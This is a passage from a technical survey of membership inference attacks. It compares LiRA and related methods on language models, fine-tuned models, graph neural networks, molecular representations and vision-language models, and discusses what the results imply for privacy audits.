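|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA beats guessing at every model size, so the near-chance results of the scores that need less computation partly reflect weak attacks. But its AUC never reaches 0.7, and more computation would hardly change that. On the 140-million-parameter model, doubling the number of shadow models whose training data included each text from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%.

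The table shows no steady trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly constant risk because the training data grew in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the share of members that LiRA identified rose steadily with model size. A larger model is therefore more exposed unless it is also trained on more data.

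Repetition also raised the risk. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model climbed from 0.573 to 0.797. (The starting value is lower than the one in the table, probably because of variation between runs and a substantially different learning rate.) The attack improved mainly in its overall ranking. When a 44-million-parameter model was trained for two passes on half the text, LiRA caught fewer members at very low false positive rates after the second pass than after the first.

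An attack's average performance can stay stable across training runs while its decisions on individual texts change. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random order. The AUC stayed close to 0.752. At a false positive rate of 2%, the decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that the attack classified the same text as a member in about half the runs. LiRA's short lists of vulnerable images also changed from run to run.

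In the same study, Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference with extraction. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members, and calculated the probability that the model would continue each text's first 50 tokens with the correct next 50. The highest probability was about 0.0067, and most were below $10^{-43}$. If training raises a continuation's probability from $10^{-50}$ to $10^{-44}$, the millionfold increase may be strong evidence of membership, but the probability is still too low for anyone ever to see the model produce the continuation.

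### What one exposure leaves behind

The most controlled evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, which made up 0.135% of the tokens, so its model served as a control that had never trained on the inserted documents.

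For 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more for the inserted document than for its partner. That makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The effect is small but consistent, since the inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs.

Scores that use only the target model barely detected membership. The plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had 0.527. The best score, at 0.566, compares each token's log-probability with its expected value under the model's distribution at that position. Subtracting the loss under the twin model raised the AUC to 0.767, but the attack still identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the candidates flagged at this false positive rate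 without the noise adjustment would be non-members.

No real attacker has such a twin. A model trained by the same recipe with the data in a different order did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745, but the public snapshot from before the final stage reached only 0.603. The results with a twin are much better than LiRA's 0.553 on a model of similar size, probably in part because the twin was trained on nearly all the same text as the target, while each of LiRA's shadow models was trained on a different random half.

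When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the comparison with the twin identified 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The average effect was similar for both, but the scores of arXiv papers varied more for reasons unrelated to membership. ArXiv papers also made up most of the inserted text, which may have added to the variation.

Evidence that is too weak for one document adds up over many. With the twin, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, while the public snapshot required 87 pairs. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) likewise pools scores from paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets, and reports success on pretrained models. Pooling helps a publisher who wants to know whether a developer used its archive more than it helps someone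 asking about a single letter.

Pooling also magnifies any difference between the groups. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became more likely by 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the effect of membership itself, because the model had been trained on other arXiv papers. When they compared 13 such papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. A claimant therefore needs non-members from the same source, however many documents they collect.

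### Fine-tuned models

Developers often train a finished model further on specialised data, which may include medical or legal records. Membership inference works considerably better on this data than on the original training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B for three passes on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia pages and medical papers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

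Before fine-tuning, the attacks did no better than chance. Afterwards, an attack using only the model's loss had AUCs between 0.645 and 0.710. Subtracting the loss under a separate public model raised the AUCs to between 0.842 and 0.916, and this attack identified 12% to 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Differences between the member and non-member texts can't explain the result, because a classifier that saw only the words scored between 0.498 and 0.528. Updating all the parameters instead of using LoRA made the model leak more.

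Later training doesn't reliably erase traces of earlier training either. Banaei and colleagues put both OLMo models through the official recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. About 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC with the twin fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### Paraphrases, near-duplicates and single paragraphs

In the membership game, a record either was or was not in the training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that this distinction is less clear for natural language. A text outside the training set may overlap heavily with texts inside it, and a reworded training text may still contain the sensitive information.

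A paraphrase of a training document is a non-member by the usual definition, and attacks tend to classify it as one. Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in members and found that the attacks classified the results as non-members, often with more confidence than they classified real non-members. An awkward substitution can raise the loss by more than a single exposure in training lowered it. Ertan and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the developer trains on a paraphrase and the attacker holds the original. All the attacks that query the model became weaker, though they stayed well above chance after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models could still answer questions about the material, so a developer may have used a work even when the attack result is negative.

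Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as text derived from LaTeX source, then scored the same papers as text derived from PDFs. The effect was about 35% as large as when the formats matched, with a wide margin of error, so someone who tests for a document in the wrong format could easily miss it.

A model may have learned the content of a *near-duplicate* from another copy. Banaei and colleagues inserted edited versions of Wikipedia pages whose originals both OLMo models had already been trained on. The extra exposure was easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.957 for unedited pages and 0.900 for pages that were new to the models. This suggests that earlier copies make a new one easier to detect. Near-duplicates complicate the definition of membership, because someone who asks a developer to delete one copy of a letter probably cares about the others too.

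Suppose the developer used one paragraph from a 20-paragraph document. If only that paragraph's tokens are affected, an effect of 0.0221 per token shrinks to about 0.001 when the attacker averages over the whole document. The differences between matched documents in the OLMo experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a document-level test would have almost no chance of detecting it.

The attacker could score each paragraph separately and label the document as training data if any paragraph passes the threshold. But if every paragraph has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, this mislabels 18% of documents outside the training set. Short passages also carry less evidence. On long arXiv papers, the AUC with the twin was 0.587 for the first 16 tokens and 0.726 for the first 4,096. The attacker has to decide whether the record is the paragraph or the document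 before choosing a test, and the results for the same file can differ depending on that decision.

### Tokens, or a single pass over a vast collection?

Most of the evidence suggests that the success of membership inference on large models depends on how developers train them. When a 44-million-parameter model was trained on half the text twice instead of all of it once, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The AUC was only 0.628 after the first pass over that half, so the repetition caused the increase.

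Banaei and colleagues found that the effect grew in proportion to the number of exposures. For arXiv papers inserted once, twice, four times and eight times, the comparison with the twin identified 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition, but the upward trend is clear. Repetition also exposes text in fine-tuned models, where a few passes near the end of training are enough.

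Training on a large collection also takes long enough for the model to forget documents. Banaei and colleagues scored every document on 24 model snapshots and found that those inserted early in the run kept at most 21% of their initial effect, while those inserted near the end kept up to 82%. The final model showed almost no difference between the two groups, because the learning rate falls during training and the early documents had a much larger effect to begin with.

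However, attacks can also be less effective when the training set is very small. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for one pass over sets of different sizes, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was lower for both much smaller and much larger sets. Duan and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall during the training of most Pythia models. After only a few training steps, a model has not fitted any text closely enough to reveal that the text was in its training set.

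Results on images suggest that the pattern isn't specific to text. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for only five passes over their data were far less exposed than those trained for up to 100, although pretraining and regularisation contributed to the difference. The best attack that Das and colleagues cite against an image generator trained on LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned pictures, identified 2.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. None of these experiments compares images and text directly, which would require applying LiRA to an image model and a language model that had each made one pass over tens of millions of records.

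Randomness in the token-level scores seems to account for a smaller part of the weakness. It made up 17% of the variance between matched documents in the OLMo experiment. The share was 45% for short posts and Wikipedia pages, so brevity is an obstacle there. It was 9% for arXiv papers, and reading beyond the first 4,096 tokens added almost nothing to the AUC.

Repetition in language is a more plausible text-specific cause. Duan and colleagues found that, in the average Wikipedia non-member, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. They argue that this overlap hides membership, and non-members with less overlap were easier to distinguish from members. But selecting non-members for low overlap can introduce the same kind of difference that Wang and colleagues warn about. GitHub code is also a counterexample, because it had the highest overlap (76.9%) yet was the easiest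 text to attack.

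## Membership inference on graphs: single nodes and whole graphs

An attacker can submit a single image to a classifier and read off a confidence score. A graph neural network bases its prediction for a node on the node's neighbours as well as the node itself, so the attacker has to decide what counts as the record and which neighbours to supply with it.

The model's task usually determines whether a record is a node, a link or a whole graph. For example, each record is a node in a protein network if the model predicts what proteins do, and a link if the model recommends friendships (Khosla, 2026, *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*).

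For a node $v$, Khosla defines the input as

$$z_v = \big(x_v,\ y_v,\ \mathcal{N}^L(v),\ \{x_u : u \in \mathcal{N}^L(v)\}\big),$$

which consists of the node's features, its label, its neighbourhood out to $L$ links, and the features of the nodes in that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood comes from whatever the attacker knows about the graph, which may differ from what the developer used in training. Two attackers can ask the same model about the same person and get different confidence scores because one of them knows more of that person's friends.

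### Inductive and transductive training

In inductive training, the developer uses only the training nodes and the links among them, so every other node is clearly a non-member.

Transductive training uses the whole graph, but only some nodes have labels that count towards the loss. Suppose a hospital has a contact network of 1,000 people and test results for 100 of them. The other 900 don't contribute to the loss directly, but message passing carries their features into their neighbours' embeddings, so they still influence the parameters. They count as members if membership means that the developer used any of a person's data, but not if it means that the developer used the person's label.

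Lassila and colleagues set transductive training aside because the data holder usually keeps such a model and uses it only to label the remaining nodes. That is a reason to expect few outside attacks, but it would not protect the 900 people if the hospital released the model. Lassila's and Khosla's experiments both used inductive training, so their results apply to the case where membership is well defined.

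### The optimal rule for a single node

In the node version of the membership game, the attacker knows every node's features, label and links, and can query the model with any graph. The variable $m_u$ is 1 if node $u$ is a member and 0 if not. Lassila and colleagues derive the rule in four steps.

1. Suppose for now that the attacker knows the membership of every node except the target $v$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $v$ is a member are the prior odds $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the base rate, multiplied by how many times more likely the model's parameters $\theta$ are if $v$ was in the training set.
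2. Assume that training produces parameters with a probability that falls exponentially with the total training loss. The comparison then depends on how much adding $v$ changes that total. The new total includes the loss on $v$ itself. It also reflects changes in the losses of members within $L$ links of $v$, where $L$ is the model's number of layers, because $v$ now contributes to their embeddings. The total change is

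$$S_v(\theta) = \ell_v(\theta) + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_L(v)} m_u \big[\ell_u^{+v}(\theta) - \ell_u^{-v}(\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell_u^{+v}$ and $\ell_u^{-v}$ are the losses on $u$ with and without $v$ in the graph.

3. To allow for difficulty, as LiRA does, the attacker compares $S_v$ with its values under other models $\varphi$ that the developer might have trained.
4. The attacker doesn't really know the other nodes' memberships, which we can write together as $M$, and so averages over the possibilities, giving more weight to those that fit the model better.

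The result is

$$P(m_v = 1 \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\sigma\left(-S_v(\theta) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[e^{-S_v(\varphi)}\big] + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts log-odds into a probability.

Suppose the target model's loss on $v$ is 0.2, and $v$ has two neighbours in the training set. Their losses are 0.1 and 0.3 with $v$ in the graph, and 0.2 and 0.5 without it. Including $v$ lowers their total loss by 0.3, so $S_v = 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. For simplicity, suppose every comparison model has a loss of 0.5 on $v$ and shows no change in the neighbours' losses. At a base rate of one half, the log-odds of membership are $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$, or a probability of 65%. An attacker who used only the loss on $v$ would get log-odds of 0.3, or 57%. The neighbours provide evidence because a model trained with $v$ used $v$'s features to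 fit their labels, and tends to do worse on them when $v$ is missing.

For images, every difference in the brackets is zero, because one photograph's loss is the same whether or not another photograph is in the collection. The sum over neighbours is therefore zero, and $S_v$ is just the loss on $v$. Lassila and colleagues show that their rule then reduces to the one Sablayrolles derived for independent records, which BASE approximates. The sum is also zero for a node that has no links, or no members within $L$ links.

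The attacker can also use the formula to choose which neighbours to supply. Every loss in it is computed on a graph containing only the supposed members and the links among them, so the best query closely resembles the graph the developer trained on.

The rule is optimal only under its assumptions. Real training methods don't draw parameters at random with exactly these probabilities, and one step of the proof is an approximation that relies on a large training set. The rule also uses the same $\lambda$ whatever the other nodes' memberships are. This is reasonable if the developer picks nodes at random, but not if the developer recruits people through their friends, because a member's friends are then more likely than other people to be members.

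### G-BASE and its results

Nobody can compute the two averages exactly, so Lassila and colleagues designed an approximation called G-BASE. For the average over other models, it uses shadow models trained on random halves of the graph. A strict version would need new shadow models for each combination of target node and guess about the other nodes' memberships. With 1,000 targets, eight guesses and eight shadow models per combination, that is 64,000 models. G-BASE instead uses the same eight shadow models for every target and guess.

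To average over memberships, the attacker draws several guesses about which nodes were in the training set. The simplest method includes each node with a probability equal to the base rate. Another runs BASE on each node separately and uses the results to set the probabilities. A slower method repeatedly changes some of the guesses and tends to keep changes that explain the model better.

Earlier attacks on nodes all followed Shokri in training a classifier on the outputs of shadow models. Lassila and colleagues compared G-BASE with such classifiers on six graphs, using two-layer GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE networks as targets. GCN blends a node's features with its neighbours' using fixed weights that depend on how many links each node has. GAT also blends them, but learns the weights. GraphSAGE processes the node's own features separately from a summary of its neighbours'.

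The table gives results with eight shadow models. The G-BASE figures use guesses weighted by BASE, and the classifier attack queries each node without its neighbours.

| Graph (target model) | AUC: classifier | AUC: BASE | AUC: G-BASE | Members caught at 1% false positives: classifier | BASE | G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (GCN) | 0.691 | 0.815 | 0.774 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| Citeseer (GAT) | 0.732 | 0.839 | 0.822 | 5.2% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
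| PubMed (GraphSAGE) | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.630 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Flickr (GCN) | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.577 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Amazon-Photo (GAT) | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.567 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| GitHub (GraphSAGE) | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.578 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

G-BASE beats the classifier on every graph, and on the four larger ones the classifier does little or no better than guessing. Also giving the classifier the model's outputs with neighbours included didn't help much, and on Cora its AUC fell from 0.691 to 0.642.

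The comparison with BASE, which treats each node as an independent record, is more mixed. On PubMed, using neighbours nearly doubles the share of members identified, but on Cora and Citeseer, which have about 3,000 nodes each, G-BASE has a lower AUC than BASE. Using more shadow models doesn't reverse this. With 128 shadow models, G-BASE reached an AUC of 0.784 on Cora, while LiRA, which doesn't use links, reached 0.892 and identified 35.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If its assumptions held, the exact rule would do at least as well as any attack that doesn't use links, so the approximations must sometimes reduce performance more than the neighbours improve it.

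Even the best results on the larger graphs would be weak evidence that any particular candidate was in the training data. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 63% of the candidates G-BASE identifies as members on PubMed would be non-members at a false positive rate of 1%.

Two features of the experiments also favour the attacker. Lassila and colleagues attacked only models whose training accuracy exceeded their test accuracy by at least 8 percentage points, because models with very small gaps are often hard to attack. They also trained the shadow models with the same settings as the target. In a separate test on Cora, the developer trained a GCN on 35% of the nodes, while the attacker used a different training algorithm to train GAT shadow models on 50%. Every attack's AUC fell by at least 10 points, and LiRA's fell by 20.

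### Which links the attacker supplies

Khosla used three graphs to measure how much the choice of links matters. Cora and PubMed are citation networks, in which linked papers usually share a subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily. On average, 83% of a paper's neighbours share its label in Cora, and 79% in PubMed. The figure is only 25% in Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles labelled by how much traffic they receive. The target models were again GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

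For each graph, Khosla selected 10% or 50% of the nodes for training, using either random or snowball sampling. Random sampling gives every node the same chance of selection and keeps the links between selected nodes. At 10%, this leaves few links. On Cora, the training nodes had an average of 0.32 links each, compared with 3.9 in the full graph, so at least two-thirds of them had none. Snowball sampling starts from ten random nodes in each class, adds up to three neighbours of each, then up to three neighbours of each new node, and so on. Researchers build social-network datasets this way, and contact tracing works similarly. Snowball sampling keeps the sample connected, but it is more likely to select nodes with many links and leaves some regions of the graph uncovered.

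The attacker then queried each trained model with one of three sets of links:

- *Original split*: links among training nodes and links among test nodes, but none between the two groups.
- *Full graph*: every link.
- *No edges*: each node on its own.

Khosla's attacker knows the true membership of 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the nodes, so it doesn't need shadow models. It trains a small neural network on the target model's outputs and losses for those nodes, then classifies the remaining ones. Few real attackers would know so much, and the reported advantage also uses the best possible threshold. The results therefore show how different members and non-members look to an attacker with inside information, rather than what an outsider could achieve. Khosla wanted to compare the sets of links, and their ranking was mostly the same at all four levels of knowledge.

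The table shows results for GCN models trained on half the nodes, with an attacker who knows 10% of the memberships. Each cell gives the train-test gap (the percentage by which accuracy falls from training nodes to test nodes), followed by the attacker's advantage.

| Graph and sampling | Original split | Full graph | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 19.9%; 0.265 | 8.3%; 0.082 | 24.1%; 0.236 |
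| Cora, snowball | 27.4%; 0.381 | 16.7%; 0.292 | 27.7%; 0.273 |
| Chameleon, random | 46.4%; 0.472 | 20.3%; 0.130 | 46.5%; 0.350 |
| Chameleon, snowball | 57.4%; 0.615 | 22.0%; 0.270 | 47.8%; 0.367 |
| PubMed, random | 2.6%; 0.027 | 0.9%; 0.008 | 3.0%; 0.022 |
| PubMed, snowball | 3.9%; 0.163 | 1.9%; 0.263 | 1.9%; 0.045 |

Each row uses the same parameters, so the columns differ only because of the query. On Cora with random sampling, adding the links between training and test nodes cuts the advantage by more than two-thirds. Each member now has neighbours that were absent in training, and each non-member has neighbours the model was trained on, so the two groups look more alike.

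The original split gives the attacker the largest advantage in five of the six rows. This fits the optimal rule, in which the best query for a member reproduces its training neighbourhood. But to build such queries, an attacker would have to know which of a node's neighbours were on the same side of the split, which is close to knowing whether the node is a member. G-BASE has to guess this. The full-graph column is more realistic for an attacker querying a service that stores the whole graph and looks up the neighbours itself.

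The attacker's advantage also depends on the model's design. On Chameleon with snowball sampling, supplying the full graph reduces the advantage from 0.615 to 0.270 against GCN, and from 0.853 to 0.558 against GraphSAGE. Khosla suggests that GraphSAGE is less affected because it keeps a node's own features separate, so an unfamiliar neighbourhood does less to hide what the model learned about the node.

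A larger training set reduced the risk. On Cora with random sampling and the original links, the advantage against GCN fell from 0.757 when the developer trained on 10% of the nodes to 0.265 at 50%.

### Risk without a matching train-test gap

A large gap between training and test accuracy is a common warning sign for membership inference. Across different graphs, Lassila and colleagues found that the two with the widest gaps, Cora and Citeseer, were also the easiest to attack. But Khosla found that within a single graph, the gap and the risk can move in opposite directions.

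On Cora with random sampling, removing all the links from the query widens the gap from 19.9% to 24.1% but lowers the advantage from 0.265 to 0.236. Without neighbours, the model makes more mistakes on test nodes, but it also behaves differently on training nodes because the query leaves out the links they had during training.

PubMed with snowball sampling shows the reverse. Supplying the full graph instead of the original split lowers the gap from 3.9% to 1.9% but raises the advantage from 0.163 to 0.263. With no edges, the gap is also 1.9%, but the advantage is only 0.045. An auditor who looked only at the gap would rate the full graph and the no-edge case equally safe, although the attacker's advantage is about six times as large with the full graph.

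The gap between training and test accuracy can also narrow mainly because the model does worse on its training nodes, rather than because it generalises better. On Chameleon with snowball sampling, supplying the full graph lowered GCN's training accuracy from 97% to 65% and raised its test accuracy from 41% to 50%.

Khosla attributes the generally higher risk under snowball sampling to uneven coverage, which leaves the model less familiar with the regions where many non-members are. Another possible explanation for the PubMed result is that the attack partly detects how many links a node has. Snowball samples favour well-connected nodes, and GCN's fixed weights can add up to more than one for such nodes, which could affect the model's confidence. The weights in GAT and in GraphSAGE's average always add up to one, and for both models the advantage on PubMed fell when the attacker supplied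 the full graph.

If this explanation is right, the attack detects a difference that existed before training, like the attacks on language models that worked because members and non-members had different dates. A classifier given only the number of links would test this, just as classifiers based on word counts tested the attacks on text. The distinction may not matter to someone in the training set, since the attacker learns of their membership either way, but it matters a great deal for measuring what the model leaks.

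### Exchangeability and privacy audits

Researchers often use membership inference to check claims of differential privacy. In its strict form, differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. An attack's true positive rate is therefore at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its false positive rate. If an auditor's attack identifies 30% of members with a 1% false positive rate, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 30 \approx 3.4$, so a claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ would be false.

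This reasoning assumes that everything the attacker learned came from the model. Audits that compare the members and non-members of a single split usually ensure this by requiring the records to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a member with a non-member gives an equally likely arrangement. Images drawn independently from one source meet this condition.

Khosla proves that nodes in inductive training need not be exchangeable. Suppose Ana is linked to Ben and Ben to Carla, and the developer trains on Ana and Ben. Ben's record lists his neighbours in the training graph, in this case only Ana. If Carla then swaps places with Ana, Ben's record still lists Ana, who is no longer in the training graph. The swapped set of records therefore has zero probability, although the original had a positive one. The theorem covers both random and snowball sampling. In transductive training, every neighbourhood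 comes from the full graph, so exchangeability holds if the developer picks the training nodes at random. It still fails under snowball sampling, where one person's inclusion depends on who was included before.

The practical danger is clearest with snowball samples, which add nodes only through neighbours already in the sample. Suppose an attacker knows all the other members, knows that the target was not one of the starting nodes, and sees that none of the target's neighbours is a member. The attacker can then be certain, without querying the model, that the target was not in the sample. This would be true even if the model had ignored its training data and satisfied the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0$. An auditor who counted this success against the model would report a violation that had not happened. Khosla concludes that an attacker's measured advantage on graphs cannot in general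 serve as a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, and calls for definitions of privacy that account for how the developer built the training graph.

Some audits are still possible under the theorem. An auditor can train many models on each of two graphs that differ only in one node and its links, then test whether an attacker can tell the two sets of models apart. Differential privacy for nodes limits how well the attacker can do this, however the developer chose the rest of the graph. With random sampling, an auditor can also take every query's neighbourhood from the full graph, so that the query's links don't reveal the split. It is a mistake to take a ready-made split, with its separated neighbourhoods, and treat the nodes like photographs.

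### Whole graphs as records

When each record is a complete graph, most of these difficulties disappear. Molecules in a training set have no links to one another, so message passing stays within each molecule, and removing one does not change the model's inputs for the others. The neighbour term in the optimal rule is zero. The attacker submits the whole molecule, so they don't have to choose which neighbours to include, and there are no unlabelled nodes outside the record to make its membership ambiguous.

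The membership inference method used on image models applies almost unchanged to models that classify whole graphs, with shadow models trained on collections of graphs. Bang Wu and colleagues adapted membership inference to graph classification in 2021. Lassila and colleagues also cite work on drug discovery, where the presence of a particular compound in a company's training data may be a trade secret.

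LiRA gains power on images by querying mirrored and slightly shifted copies, but this is harder to do with graphs. The nearest equivalent is to list a graph's nodes in a different order, but a graph neural network combines neighbours regardless of order, so the output is the same and the attacker learns nothing new. Altering the graph itself may turn it into a different record, since a molecule with one bond removed is a different molecule. Whole graphs can also be less independent than they look. Chemists often make families of compounds that share most of their structure, and a model trained on several of them may be confident about another that was not in its training data. Near-duplicate documents cause the same problem in text.

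The differences matter more when the model outputs only its predicted label. The simplest attack calls a graph a member if the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right on 95% of its training graphs and 80% of others, the attack identifies 95% of members but also mislabels 80% of non-members as members, an advantage of 0.15. It cannot single out a few members with confidence, because it gives the same answer for every graph the model classifies correctly.

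On images, a stronger label-only attack estimates how far an image lies from the boundary where the predicted label changes, since training tends to push that boundary away from members. The attacker adds small amounts of noise to the image and counts how often the label stays the same. The same method can be used on graphs whose nodes have continuous features, such as sensor measurements. The attacker adds noise to the features, leaves the links unchanged, and uses a shadow model to set the threshold for calling a node a member.

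Measuring how much an input must change before the model's label changes carries over less well when the information is in the links or in categories such as the type of atom, because these can't change by small amounts. The attacker can count how many links have to change instead, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, which gives 435 ways to add or remove one link and 94,395 ways to change two. Many of the resulting molecules would be chemically impossible, and a model's predictions for them may reveal little about whether it trained on the real one.

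## The same attack on the same data in different forms

LiRA's scores are highest on the citation network Cora, lower on CIFAR-10 photographs and lowest on web text, but any of several differences between the experiments could explain this ranking. The image classifiers trained on about 25,000 photographs for up to 100 passes, Cora has only about 3,000 nodes, and the largest language-model training sets held about 50 million texts. The networks, the number of shadow models and the measures of success also differed.

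To find out how the form of the data affects an attack, researchers have to hold other factors fixed. Khosla did this for graphs alone, by querying the same trained model with different sets of links. A few other studies change the form of the data while keeping the records or the attack the same.

### One molecule in six forms

Chemists can describe a molecule in several ways. A graph lists its atoms and bonds. SMILES notation writes them as a line of text; ethanol, for example, is "CCO". A fingerprint is a row of zeros and ones, each recording whether the molecule contains a certain pattern of atoms. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) compared graphs, SMILES strings and four types of fingerprint.

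The study trained models on four datasets to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier (859 training molecules), causes mutations (3,264), binds to a particular enzyme (48,837) or blocks a potassium channel in the heart (137,853). For each dataset and form, it tuned and trained a target model, trained ten shadow models, and ran LiRA and RMIA using only the target's outputs. It repeated the procedure 20 times with new random splits.

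Krüger and colleagues mainly measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of zero, which is the share of members that score higher than every non-member. They gave the attacker two members for every non-member, so a random ranking would put about two members above the highest-scoring non-member.

On most of the blood–brain barrier models, the attacks identified between 9 and 26 of the 859 training molecules. In one typical case, LiRA identified 23, and LiRA and RMIA together identified 53. These are small shares, but a competitor can learn from each identified compound what the company is probably researching.

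Graph models leaked the least on all four datasets and under both attacks. Their median true positive rate was on average 66% (±6 points) lower than the medians for the other forms. On the two larger datasets, they were the only models on which neither attack beat guessing. They were also the least exposed at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 66% is based on small counts, since a drop from 15 identified molecules to 5 would be about that size and guessing would identify two.

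Differences in accuracy don't explain the result. On the potassium-channel data, the graph and SMILES models were both more accurate than the fingerprint models, but the attacks still identified training molecules from the SMILES models.

Leakage fell as the datasets grew, but part of the fall may come from the measure. The smallest experiment had about 430 non-members and the largest about 69,000, and it is harder for a member to outscore all 69,000 than all 430. This doesn't affect the comparison between forms, because the number of non-members was the same for every form.

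Unusual molecules were easier to identify, as unusual images are. Of the 23 molecules identified in the typical case, 21 could not cross the blood–brain barrier, although 76% of the dataset can. The training loss gave extra weight to the rarer label, which may have made those molecules easier to memorise. The form used to represent the molecules also partly determined which ones were identified. Attacks on models using two closely related fingerprints identified many of the same molecules, but for other forms the overlap varied with the dataset and the attack.

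### The graph or the network?

Krüger and colleagues changed the network along with the form of the data. They used a plain feed-forward network for fingerprints and a message-passing network for graphs. For SMILES strings, they used an encoder pretrained on ChEMBL, a large public collection of molecules, followed by a convolutional network. The study therefore shows that one combination of form and network leaks less than the others, but not whether the form or the network is responsible.

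The differences in leakage seem more likely to come from how each network processes its input than from how much information the input contains. A SMILES string describes the same atoms and bonds as the graph. One of the fingerprints has only 166 positions and contains much less information about a molecule than the graph does, yet models using it leaked more.

Krüger and colleagues think it very unlikely that LiRA and RMIA are simply weaker against message-passing networks, because the two attacks agreed, both use only the model's outputs, and both had worked in earlier studies when the shadow models' architecture differed from the target's. But the shadow models all trained for 15 passes through the training data, while the targets trained until their performance on validation data stopped improving. If message-passing networks needed a different number of passes from the others, their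 shadow models would have imitated the targets less closely. The study also used ten shadow models, which is few for LiRA. A stronger attack might narrow the gap. No replication or rebuttal appears to have been published as of December 2026.

Earlier work on graphs seems to conflict with this finding. In *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) concluded that structural information contributes more to leakage from graph neural networks than overfitting does. Both findings can be right, because they attacked single nodes, whose links join separate records, whereas a molecule's bonds all lie inside one record.

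Even for single nodes, more message passing can reduce leakage. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020), increasing a GCN from two layers to six lowered the attack's accuracy by 8%, although the gap between training and test accuracy widened. The proposed explanation is that each extra layer mixes in information from more distant nodes, which makes the nodes' embeddings more alike. Something similar could happen to the atoms in a molecule, but we can't tell from Krüger and colleagues' results because they let automatic tuning choose the number of message-passing steps.

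### The same question with and without its image

A vision-language model takes an image and text, converts the image into embeddings that its language model can process, and answers in text. An attacker can therefore apply the loss-based attacks used against language models to the same record with or without its image.

Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2025), in *Lost in Modality*, ran six attacks, with and without images, on four models whose developers had reported training on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. The members came from its training questions and the non-members from its test questions. AUCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.525 for the text alone and from 0.475 to 0.530 with the image. Adding the image never changed an AUC by more than about 0.03. This is weak evidence that images add no risk, because the attacks detected almost nothing in either condition and so couldn't show whether images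 make a difference. Tong and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

The scores changed much more when the non-members came from AI2D, a separate set of questions about diagrams. On one model, adding the image lowered the AUC of Min-K% from 0.715 to 0.409. Tong and colleagues interpret such drops as images masking the evidence of membership. But an attack with an AUC below 0.5 still separates the groups, because an attacker can reverse its decisions. Adding the image lowered another attack's AUC on the same model from 0.442 to 0.295, but with the decisions reversed, the AUC rose from 0.558 to 0.705. Since members and non-members came from different datasets, either change may reflect differences between the datasets rather than membership.

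### Test sets for images and for text

In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) extended the check that Das and colleagues had run on text. They trained simple classifiers on features of the records, such as textures in the images, without querying the target model. The table compares their AUCs with the best AUCs other researchers had reported for attacks on a model.

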